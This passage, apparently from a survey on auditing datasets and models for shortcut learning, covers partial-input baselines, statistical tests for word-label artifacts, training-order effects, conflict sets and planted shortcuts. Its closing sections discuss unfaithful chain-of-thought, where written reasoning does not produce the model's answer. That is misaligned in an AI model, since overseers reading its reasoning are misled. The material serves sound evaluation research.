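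Without images, the model gave the right option an average probability of 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, and 24.2% on MMStar, another visual test. Both are about what guessing gives, so an ordinary test with the images removed and without fine-tuning would have made the two look equally clean. Fine-tuning raised the first by 13.6 points and the second by only 5.4. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and its answers are lopsided in ways that a person could have found by counting. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU. The auditor has to keep related items in the same part of the data, since two questions about the same video can otherwise leak answers from one part to another.

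### Baselines that receive only position, length or format

The simplest baselines don't use the content of the input. They are especially useful when the labels follow a convention. One example is failure attribution, in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where the run went wrong.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on its data, because of how the failures were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find the first action after which the goal was out of reach, and only 66 runs had one. In the others, the agent had given up, and the label marked the step where it did so, which is nearly always at the end. On runs with a confirmed decisive action, the accuracy of the last-step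 rule fell to near chance.

An auditor can account for position artifacts by reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best position rule. The candidate rules are to always pick the first, middle or last position. The auditor selects the most accurate rule on a random half of the items, measures its accuracy on the other half, and averages the results over many splits. Selecting and measuring on the same items would overstate the rule's accuracy.

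They also tested length and found a difference between task types that pooling would have hidden. A randomly chosen failed run was longer than a randomly chosen successful one 74% of the time on airline tasks, but only 46% of the time on retail tasks. An auditor who checked only the retail tasks would have concluded that length was harmless.

A format cue can be stronger than either. In Who&When Pro, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the builders created failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. For one agent, ALFAgent, the log contained no written reasoning after that step. The rule "name the last step that has reasoning" was therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, even though it ignores what the reasoning says. A rule based on position alone was right in only 2 of the 311, so an auditor who tested only position would have passed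 the data.

Even without that boundary, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs, although it scored each step without comparing it to the others. GPT-4.1, which had the whole log, found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs. In a second agent's logs, where the reasoning usually ran to the end, the classifier still found 95.2% of the errors.

### A statistical test for single features

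Partial-input baselines show that part of the input predicts the label, but not which feature is responsible. To find the feature, an auditor can count how often each candidate appears with each label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard for language-understanding tasks: no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. They call tasks that meet this standard *competency problems*. In a balanced dataset of positive and negative items, half of the items containing "amazing" should then be positive, because what the word implies depends on its context.

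The test compares the observed share of a label with the expected one:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in p̂, so z measures how far p̂ is from p₀ in units of that variation.

In the two-number data, "second" is the right answer for 900 of 1,000 items, when we would expect 500. The standard deviation of the proportion expected by chance is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, so z = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.0158, or about 25.3, which is well above any sensible threshold.

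A word that occurs in 200 items, 120 of them positive, is a weak feature. The chance variation is 0.0354, so z is about 2.8. A deviation that large in either direction happens by chance about once in 200 tries. An auditor who tests 10,000 harmless words should therefore expect nearly 50 like it, though each would look suspicious if it were the only word tested. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 10,000 raises the threshold for z from about 2.0 to about 4.6, so this word falls below it. To reach the new threshold, about 66% of the word's 200 items would have to be positive, or 60% of more than 500 items.

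The word could still be an artifact, but 200 items are too few to distinguish a real 60% from chance when the auditor is also checking 9,999 other words. Someone who had suspected this word beforehand could fairly test it alone.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 for the three labels and an overall error rate of 1%. A very large number passed, including many common words with a slight lean, such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information. In a balanced dataset, this depends only on the share of a word's examples that have a given label, so these common words rank low.

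More data makes such artifacts easier to detect but does not weaken them. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws items from a clean pool but discards a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The positive share of the remaining "amazing" items is 1/(2 − r), which is 60% when r is one third. This share stays the same however many items the writer produces, while z grows with the square root of the number of "amazing" items, from 2.8 at 200 to 8.9 at 2,000.

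For the same reason, a shortcut can have a high z even if a model would gain almost nothing by relying on it. With 20,000 occurrences, for example, a share of 51.7% passes the corrected threshold. An auditor should therefore check the share and the number of affected items as well as z.

Models do seem to learn these slight correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect within real sentences could be different.

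Researchers disagree about whether every correlation of this kind is an artifact. Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding, every one is. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) cites a reply by Eisenstein, who argues that such correlations arise naturally in most language tasks and that someone who knows the domain must decide which are harmful. Eisenstein's position is more practical. The word "amazing" really is more common in positive reviews, and a company that only wants to sort its reviews may be happy to use that correlation. The z-test finds candidate artifacts, but someone still has to compare them with the intended computation.

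### Searching for compound features

Many shortcuts involve more than one word. For example, an SNLI worker might write a contradiction by changing "a man is walking" to "a woman is walking". Counting the word "woman" captures this swap only loosely.

Friedman and colleagues search for such patterns by fitting a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, to the unlabelled training items. This produces a tree for every sentence. For datasets of sentence pairs, a single tree covers both sentences and shows which words the writer kept, replaced, added or deleted. They then rank every tree fragment by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing whether the fragment is present reduces uncertainty about the label.

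| Dataset | Pattern | Training items | Share with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Subject replaced by its opposite (man/woman) | 1,235 | 91.1% contradiction |
| SNLI | Verb replaced by its opposite (standing/sitting) | 695 | 92.6% contradiction |
| IMDb film reviews | High rating in the text ("10/10") | 486 | 98.8% positive |
| IMDb film reviews | Running time ("90 minutes") | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |
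| Quora question pairs | Both questions on the same popular topic | 2,179 | 82.9% paraphrase |

These patterns also identify items that a model is likely to get wrong. BERT classified 99.4% of the validation items correctly when a swapped verb signaled a contradiction, and 55.6% when it did not. The main drawback is that parsing sentence pairs is slow. Friedman and colleagues had to leave out long pairs, about 20% of SNLI and 30% of the Quora data, so the method is a poor fit for documents or agent logs.

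Newer tools use language models to propose the patterns. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model batches of training items without their labels and ask for surface regularities. The model writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any item, so the researchers can count its matches across the whole sample. They keep a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns. It misses fewer weak artifacts than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. From 5,000 MultiNLI items, this process recovered two well-known biases, negation and word overlap between the sentences.

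Asking a language model to read a dataset and report any patterns it finds is less dependable. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in a larger collection. A language model that read the collection in batches found the correlations inconsistently, and its results changed when the researchers reshuffled the texts. The researchers also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They recovered the planted correlations by counting which features occurred together. Both this tool and UNMASK use language models to provide the terms for describing the data and ordinary statistics to check for correlations, which seems the right way to combine them.

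### An artifact in the data may go unused

None of these checks shows what a full model will do. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "Easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "Hard" items, which it got wrong. DIIN, a strong model of the time, scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance, but the classifier scores 0% on the Hard items by definition, so a model that learned only the classifier's rule would also have scored close to 0%.

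Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on the full input ignore context. They took items that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly and edited the premise or other context so that the right label changed. The full-input models still used the context, even though the rest of the input contained a strong signal. Unlike a partial-input baseline, which can only learn the artifact, a full model can learn how the label depends on the context.

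The same artifact can also affect one model and not another. Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning in the ALFAgent logs so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the faulty step. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the benchmark's labels, lost 4 and 9 points of accuracy. Four models that had been trained on those labels started at 99.7% or higher and lost between 31 and 99 points. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. In sentiment data, they found patterns that predicted the label, but the models relied on none of them.

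### A failed baseline does not prove the data clean

Feng and colleagues show the opposite error with a modified version of SNLI. They add one meaningless code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gives the label:

| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
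| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a hypothesis-only or premise-only baseline can't use the code to predict the label, and the z-score of every code word is zero. But a model that receives both sentences can reach 100% accuracy by memorising the nine combinations of code words.

Real data contain milder versions of these artifacts. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone and reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" correctly switched the model's prediction to contradiction. Training captions that end in "camera" often describe people smiling at one, although the presence of a camera doesn't rule out crying.

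Dataset checks should include baselines that combine small pieces from different parts of the input, as well as baselines that drop a whole part. These still cannot catch every shortcut. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who could list every way to cheat would nearly have a rule-based solution to the task. Discarding the items that a baseline solves does not guarantee a dataset free of artifacts either. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

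### Regularities in the order of training examples

Every check so far treats a dataset as a collection of separate items. Training, however, presents them in a sequence, and the sequence can matter even when the items are identical. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 9,973, meaning that the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. The models shared their starting weights, data and settings, and differed only in the order of the examples:

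| Order of examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, same order every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| New random order every pass (the usual practice) | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes, equal to chance |

LeDoux's explanation starts from the fact that each update moves the weights, and so changes the gradient that the next batch produces. To a first approximation, the gradient of batch B after an update on batch A is

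∇L_B − ηH_B∇L_A

where η is the learning rate and H_B describes how the loss on batch B curves. The second term depends on which batch came before. Under constant reshuffling, these terms point in varying directions and largely cancel out over time. A repeated order applies the same push on every pass, which can help or hurt.

There is good evidence that information from the order ended up in the weights. Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies. In all six runs with the first ordering, the strongest frequency in the model's number representations was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. The number 99 appears in the sorting rule but plays no part in the task.

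The effect is unlikely to be as large in ordinary training. LeDoux acknowledges that in this task almost any fixed order happens to contain useful wave patterns. With a smaller modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, training succeeded with every ordering tested. Under the strongest regularisation tried, repeating one random order reduced the number of passes by only about 9%. In the main experiment, LeDoux ran the reshuffled condition with only one seed. Changing the order also changed which examples shared a batch, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

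The repeated orders were not shortcuts either, because the models trained on them answered unseen pairs correctly. All four models had the same dataset, so an auditor could not have predicted from its items which would learn to add. Looking for patterns in the file order would not have been enough, since one of the successful orders was random and worked because it was repeated. The training record therefore needs to include the order of the examples and whether it changed between passes. When one model prepares another's training data, LeDoux recommends that an independent process shuffle the examples so that the first model cannot control their order.

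## Testing the trained model with counterfactual inputs

Dataset checks show which shortcuts would work, but not whether a trained model uses them. An auditor can test this by editing the model's inputs and comparing its answers before and after. This requires no access to the weights, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

### Building the test items

The auditor takes a sample of ordinary test items and works on one suspected shortcut at a time:

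1. State the shortcut as a rule that gives a definite answer to every item. "The model relies on position" is too vague, but "say the second number" will do.
2. Change one feature of each item so that the shortcut and the intended computation give different answers. The edited items form the conflict set.
3. Work out the right answer to every edited item again.
4. Make a control version of each item, with an edit of the same size that leaves the shortcut and the intended computation in agreement.
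5. Run the model on the original, conflict and control versions with the same prompt and settings.

In the two-number task, changing "17, 42" to "42, 17" changes the shortcut's answer (the second number) but not the right answer (the larger number). Changing "17, 42" to "57, 42" changes the right answer to 57 but leaves the shortcut's answer at 42. Both kinds of edit are worth using because a model that is insensitive to small changes in its input would pass the first test, and a model that switches its answer after any edit would pass the second.

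Recomputing the correct answer after changing an input is easy to forget. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change which letter is correct. Reordering the lines of an arithmetic problem doesn't affect the answer if every line defines a new variable, but it can if one line overwrites a variable set by another.

The control edit should match the conflict edit in everything except the conflict. Swapping the numbers in "17, 42" changes the number in both positions, so a fair control is "23, 51", which also changes both but keeps the larger number second. If the model fails on the controls too, the position of the larger number does not explain the failures.

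The features to vary are the ones on the list of possible shortcuts. For large language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds some that are easy to overlook, such as writing style and the influence of the other answer options. It also cites a test that varies a single feature. GPT-4 was asked to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and it scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others. The procedure is the same for every shift, so a model that carried it out should not have scored so differently across shifts, but the low scores don't show what GPT-4 did instead.

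### Shortcut or general brittleness

The *shortcut rate* is the share of conflict-set items on which the model gives the shortcut's answer. A report should include it alongside separate accuracies for ordinary items, the conflict set and the controls.

Suppose a model answers reading questions with four options, and the longest option was right in 90% of its training data. An auditor picks 200 such questions from the test set and lengthens a wrong option in each until it is the longest. The model answers 30 correctly (a conflict-set accuracy of 15%) and picks the longest option on the other 170 (a shortcut rate of 85%). The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the true shortcut rate is probably between 80% and 90%. An ordinary test set could hide this problem. If the longest option is right in 90% of its questions and the model answers all of those correctly, the model scores 0.9 × 100%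 + 0.1 × 15% = 91.5%.

A low score on edited items doesn't by itself point to a shortcut. The model might be brittle, meaning that it fails after any unfamiliar change, or the edited items might simply be harder. These explanations predict different errors. The figures below are invented, like the case itself:

| Explanation | Right | Shortcut's answer | Other wrong answers | Accuracy on controls |
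|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the shortcut | 30 | 170 | 0 | High |
| The model guesses after any edit | 50 | 50 | 100 | About 25% |
| The conflict items are harder | 110 | 30 | 60 | High |

If the model's 170 errors were unrelated to length, it would have chosen the longest option in about a third of them, or 57. It chose the longest option in all 170. The guessing model also has a shortcut rate of 25% although it uses no shortcut, so a shortcut rate means little unless we know what rate undirected errors would produce.

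When a task has only two possible answers, every error is the shortcut's answer, so the shortcut rate is 100% minus the accuracy. Accuracy far below 50% then points to a shortcut. Scoring counterfactual pairs also helps. A model that always answers with the second number and a model that guesses at random both get half of the single items right, but the first never gets both members of a pair right, while the guesser does 25% of the time.

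An intermediate shortcut rate is harder to interpret. A rate of 40% could come from a model that compares the numbers when they are far apart but uses position when they are close. Sorting the conflict items by a likely cause, here the gap between the numbers, can reveal this pattern.

### Two early test sets

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a conflict set for natural language inference. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI label a pair "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In the training data, 2,158 items support this rule and 261 contradict it. HANS contains pairs on which the rule fails, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". It also tests two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken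 run of the premise's words or a complete grammatical unit within the premise.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS items where the rules give the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. On items where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken runs of words and 16% for grammatical units. Guessing would have scored 50%.

McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They generated the sentences from templates in which every noun was a plausible subject or object of the verb, so a model could not use plausibility to choose its answer. They used only verbs that MultiNLI contains at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. They also tested crowd workers, who found HANS harder than MultiNLI but were right on 75% of the items that fit the rules and 77% of those that broke them. BERT's errors were almost all on items that broke the rules,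 so difficulty is a poor explanation for them.

Every item in HANS has complete word overlap, so HANS alone could not distinguish a model that follows these rules from one that always answers "entailment". BERT's score on MultiNLI, where the labels vary, shows that it does not always give that answer. This is one reason to report ordinary accuracy alongside accuracy on the conflict set.

Contrast sets are less targeted. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts on ten datasets to edit test items by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. They advise against consulting a model during the editing, since that would fit the items to one model's weaknesses. One of the datasets, DROP, is a reading test that involves numbers and the order of events. Its questions about which event came first tended to follow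 the order of the passage, so the experts reordered the events in the question or the passage, or swapped their dates.

A strong model's score on DROP fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited items. It answered every item in a set correctly, including the original, only 39.0% of the time. It scored lower on items with reordered events (47.3) than on those with extra reasoning steps (67.5), as it would if it relied on passage order. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the other datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items.

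Contrast sets are built without targeting a specific shortcut, so they have no shortcut rate, and a drop in the score could have several causes. However, they can catch shortcuts that nobody had thought of. As Gardner and colleagues point out, they can show that a model is wrong near a given item but cannot confirm that it is right, since no set covers every possible edit. The same limit applies to HANS and every other test described here.

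### Planting a shortcut on purpose

An auditor working with collected data has to guess the shortcut, but researchers who generate their own data can plant one and know exactly what it predicts for every test item. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with small transformers that evaluate nested expressions, such as add(square(2), 1), using arithmetic modulo 10.

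Yang and colleagues compared two models with essentially the same architecture, trained on the same expressions. One wrote a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and had access to all of it at every point. The other was a *recursive* model, which opens a fresh context for each sub-expression, works there, and passes only the result back. For each planted shortcut, the researchers built a training set in which some signal in the full written working always matched the answer, and a test set in which it no longer did. The recursive model had no access to the signal in either set.

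One construction uses the expression add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long sub-expression with the value z. In training, Y is always (z − z⁴) mod 10, so the answer is always z, and a model can copy z from earlier in its working instead of doing the addition. For example, if z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. At test time, Y is a fresh digit. If z is 3 and Y is 6, the right answer is 7, but copying still gives 3.

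Another test uses only a token's position as the cue, in a task where the model must say whether a sum is even. Yang and colleagues kept only training examples in which the position of the final answer token in the working, odd or even, matched the label, and built a conflict set from examples in which it did not. Somebody reading the working would be unlikely to notice this cue, because it doesn't appear in the words or numbers. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on new items like those in training but 9.7% on the conflict set, where it followed the position on the other 90.3% of items. These models learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, which probably made odd and even positions easy to tell apart.

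The results for all six constructions, on 300 conflict items each, were:

| Signal that matched the answer in training | Chain of thought: accuracy | Chain of thought: shortcut rate | Recursive model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from deep in the working | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number used in a step whose result is discarded | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
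| The sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| The sum of the positions where an inner result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

With the sum of the last three results, the chain-of-thought model was almost always wrong. Its answer matched the shortcut's 79.7% of the time, and about a fifth of its answers were neither right nor the shortcut's. Because there are nine wrong digits, undirected errors would have matched the shortcut only about 11% of the time, so the 79.7% match rate is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut. The odd-or-even task has only two possible answers, so the evidence there is that the model's 9.7% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

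The recursive model is a control for difficulty because it answered the same test items without access to the signal. Its accuracy on the copying task fell from 100% to 87.3%, so the shortcut may not explain the other model's entire drop in accuracy.

Hiding part of the input blocks a shortcut only if the remaining input does not encode the same signal. The copying task squares z twice for this reason. Fourth powers can end only in 0, 1, 5 or 6, so the recursive model cannot work back to z. In a variant where each value of z led to a different visible number, the recursive model could also learn the planted shortcut.

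Another experiment in the same paper shows why low accuracy on unusual inputs is weaker evidence of a shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained both models on working of up to 595 tokens. When the working was 1.5 to 2 times that length, the chain-of-thought model scored 14.2% and the recursive model 99.6%. A shortcut could cause this, but the chain-of-thought model had also never trained its vectors for positions so far along the sequence, and might have failed there whatever rule it had learned. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these errors what the model learned, which is why they planted the shortcuts.

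They also prove a result that suggests a test for when nobody knows what the shortcut might be. The test is to give the model a sub-problem from the working by itself. Suppose the model's rule, which reads the whole working, takes fewer bits to describe than the shortest rule that fits the training data by reading only the sub-problem. Then the model gets at least one training sub-problem right within the working and wrong alone. If it gave the same answers in both settings, its rule would also fit the data by reading only the sub-problem, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such rule.

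*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six types of shortcut and found that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduced reliance on them. This result may be compatible with the findings of Yang and colleagues, because its shortcuts were biases in the datasets, while Yang and colleagues put theirs in the reasoning steps. Written reasoning may well weaken the first kind of shortcut and make the second possible.

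### Shuffled premises and the shortcut that remained

When training problems list their premises in the order the solution uses them, the natural fix is to shuffle the premises. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied what a model learns with and without shuffling. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d, what is c?", with all arithmetic modulo 23. The model had to answer without writing any intermediate results.

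The training problems had between one and five steps. Every step after the first combined the previous variable with a number. Addition and subtraction were equally likely, and the variable was equally likely to come before or after the number. Lin and colleagues removed test problems that shared their opening steps with a training problem, so that the model could not reuse an intermediate result it had memorised.

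With the premises always in solution order, the model scored 100% on new problems of the lengths it had trained on, 99% on problems with one extra step, and nearly 90% on problems with two extra steps.

Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to check how the model did this. When they changed the first number in a problem, the effect appeared at the end of the first step, then at the end of the second step in later layers, and so on. They next changed several numbers while keeping an intermediate result fixed. For example, "a=4+6, d=a+5" and "a=4+1, d=a+10" both make d equal to 15. The effect of this change faded after the second step, but it stayed strong when the edit also changed d. The model therefore seems to have used the value of d in later steps, not the numbers used to compute it.

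Another test limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens, so a six-token window covers only the current step. With that window, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the previous step's result.

This is good evidence that the model computed step by step, but its method also depended on an artifact. Lin and colleagues point out that each step used the variable the model had just computed, so the model never had to find a variable by name. A conflict set for this shortcut would contain problems in which a step needs a variable other than the one just computed.

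Shuffling the premises in training makes that rule useless, but the model trained this way did not reliably learn to look variables up instead. Its accuracy on five-step problems was 43% with the premises in forward order, 38% in reverse and 37% in random order. An auditor who tested only whether premise order affected accuracy would have found little wrong apart from the low scores.

The cause became visible when Lin and colleagues sorted the five-step problems by how many steps subtract a variable, as in 5−a:

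| Steps that subtract a variable | Accuracy, forward order | Accuracy, reverse order | Accuracy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| One | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| Two | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Three | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Four | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Guessing among 23 possible answers would score about 4%, so two subtracted variables were enough to reduce the model to chance.

According to Lin and colleagues, the model chains the numbers together without computing the variables. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", adding the numbers with their printed signs gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct, and the order of the premises doesn't affect the sum. If the middle step is changed to "b=3−a", subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2, so c is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. Adding the numbers with their printed signs would give 15. To get the right answer, the model has to identify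 which numbers went into a.

Shuffling therefore removed the benefit of assuming that the needed variable was the latest one. But it left the model relying on the assumption that each number counts with the sign printed in front of it, which still helped on many problems.

Several findings favour this account over the simpler one that subtracting a variable is hard. The accuracy of the model trained on fixed-order premises varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even on seven-step problems. A lack of training examples doesn't explain the first big drop either. A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 42% of five-step problems have exactly one such step, while 32% have none. Problems with exactly one were probably the most common type in the training data, yet the model whose accuracy dropped solved at most a fifth of them.

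This account is still oversimplified, because the model had learned more than chaining. It solved all the two-step problems, including those that subtract a variable, and 83% of the forward-order three-step problems with one subtracted variable. It seems to have handled subtracted variables in short problems but lost track of them in longer ones.

Lin and colleagues also do not report a shortcut rate, only accuracies, and their rule is not quite precise enough to predict a particular wrong answer. In the example above, a model that attached the minus sign to the 3 would answer 9, not 15. Counting how often the wrong answers matched each version of the rule would have been a stronger test than the fall in accuracy.

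The original model was too inaccurate to analyse, so Lin and colleagues got their patching evidence for chaining from a larger GPT-2 that they had initialised from pretrained weights. They compared three-step problems with different kinds of steps. When a step added a variable, or subtracted a number from one, only the numbers and the output position affected the answer. When a step subtracted a variable, the token that named the variable mattered too. This fits the chaining account. But on five-step problems in forward order, the larger model scored between 97% and 99% with one, two or three subtracted variables, and 5% with four, so it was not simply adding up the printed numbers. This makes the patching results weaker evidence of why the smaller model failed.

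When Lin and colleagues increased the number of problem templates to 50,000 per length, accuracy on forward problems with four subtracted variables rose from 5% to 25%. It reached 47% when they used ten times as many templates for five-step problems. They conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. The results could also reflect slow learning from rare examples, since only about one in 256 five-step problems subtracts a variable at every opportunity.

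They ran a similar test on the leading models of 2024, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. When GPT-4o was told to answer three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of premise order. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The pattern was similar for problems about people's apples instead of variables.

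Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of about three minutes under this condition, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The estimated horizon doubles every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. GPT-4o's scores are therefore a poor guide to current models' accuracy. But a longer horizon doesn't show how a model gets its answers, and newer models could still be chaining numbers, only over more steps. Rerunning the subtraction test on problems long enough to challenge a 2026 model would help determine whether they are.

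### Sensitivity inside the model is a different matter

For premise order, it would be misleading to skip the behavioural test and check only whether the model's activations change with the artifact. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) problems made of rules such as F(3)=7 and G(7)=−2. The models had to work out G(F(3)) and ignore rules that did not apply. Each problem appeared in 50 orders, all with the same answer.

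Tao measured the distance between the average activations for different orders, relative to the spread among different problems in the same order. The more accurate models showed more separation, the opposite of what we would expect if good reasoning meant ignoring order. The rank correlation between separation and accuracy was 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three versions of the task, although the last became inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size.

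These correlations show that a model can represent the order of the premises and still answer correctly. They don't show that representing the order helps, because they are only correlations across models, many of them related. To find out whether order drives the answers, an auditor has to reorder the premises and check whether the answers change.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Counterfactual tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on models whose reasoning nobody can read. In COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought"), a model feeds its final-layer activations back in as input for several steps instead of writing words. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

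They first swapped the hidden steps between questions, so that a model answered one question using steps it had produced for another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it. When the same base model reasoned in words, swapping the written steps lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping changed 8% to 23% of the answers when the steps were hidden, and 53% to 75% when they were written.

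The answers therefore depended little on what the hidden steps contained. This alone doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, because a model could compute the answer properly from the question without using the hidden steps. The researchers had also fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, whereas MMLU tests knowledge more than multi-step logic, so the hidden steps may have been of little use on it.

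Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test for shortcuts directly. For multiple-choice questions, they skewed the data so that certain options were correct more often. For open-ended questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, they added a passage that was full of material related to the answer but never stated it. They report that COCONUT consistently exploited these artifacts, and conclude that it appears to reason but relies on shortcuts.

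The option test is easier to interpret than the passage test because an option's position has nothing to do with whether it is correct. A model is often right to use a relevant passage, so to isolate a shortcut, the test passage has to point to a wrong answer, and a control passage of the same length should point to no answer.

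## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

When a model reasons in words, an auditor can edit the reasoning as well as the question. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and sells 8 eggs, and a model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. The answer is 28." Every step is right, but that doesn't show the model used the steps to compute its answer. It could have settled on 28 before writing anything, or answered 28 because that was the last number in the text.

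These two possibilities concern different stages. The model first writes the reasoning, and may or may not compute anything as it does so. It then turns the finished reasoning into an answer, a stage researchers call *readout*. A model could compute every number while writing the reasoning, then only copy the last one at readout.

Failures can occur during generation or readout. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a generation failure, in which an open-weight model committed to an answer before writing its reasoning. The reasoning was often sound step by step but did not influence the answer. Most editing experiments test readout instead.

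### How to edit the reasoning

The usual method is to give the model a question together with some reasoning, as if the model had just written it, and then add a marker that calls for the answer. The auditor edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists several common edits, and other studies add shuffling and filler:

- put a mistake into a step;
- remove some of the steps;
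- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once;
- paraphrase a step;
- shuffle the steps, lines or words;
- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of a similar length.

If a mistake in one step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that step, or it may have recovered the right value from a later one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rules out the second possibility by deleting everything after the corrupted step.

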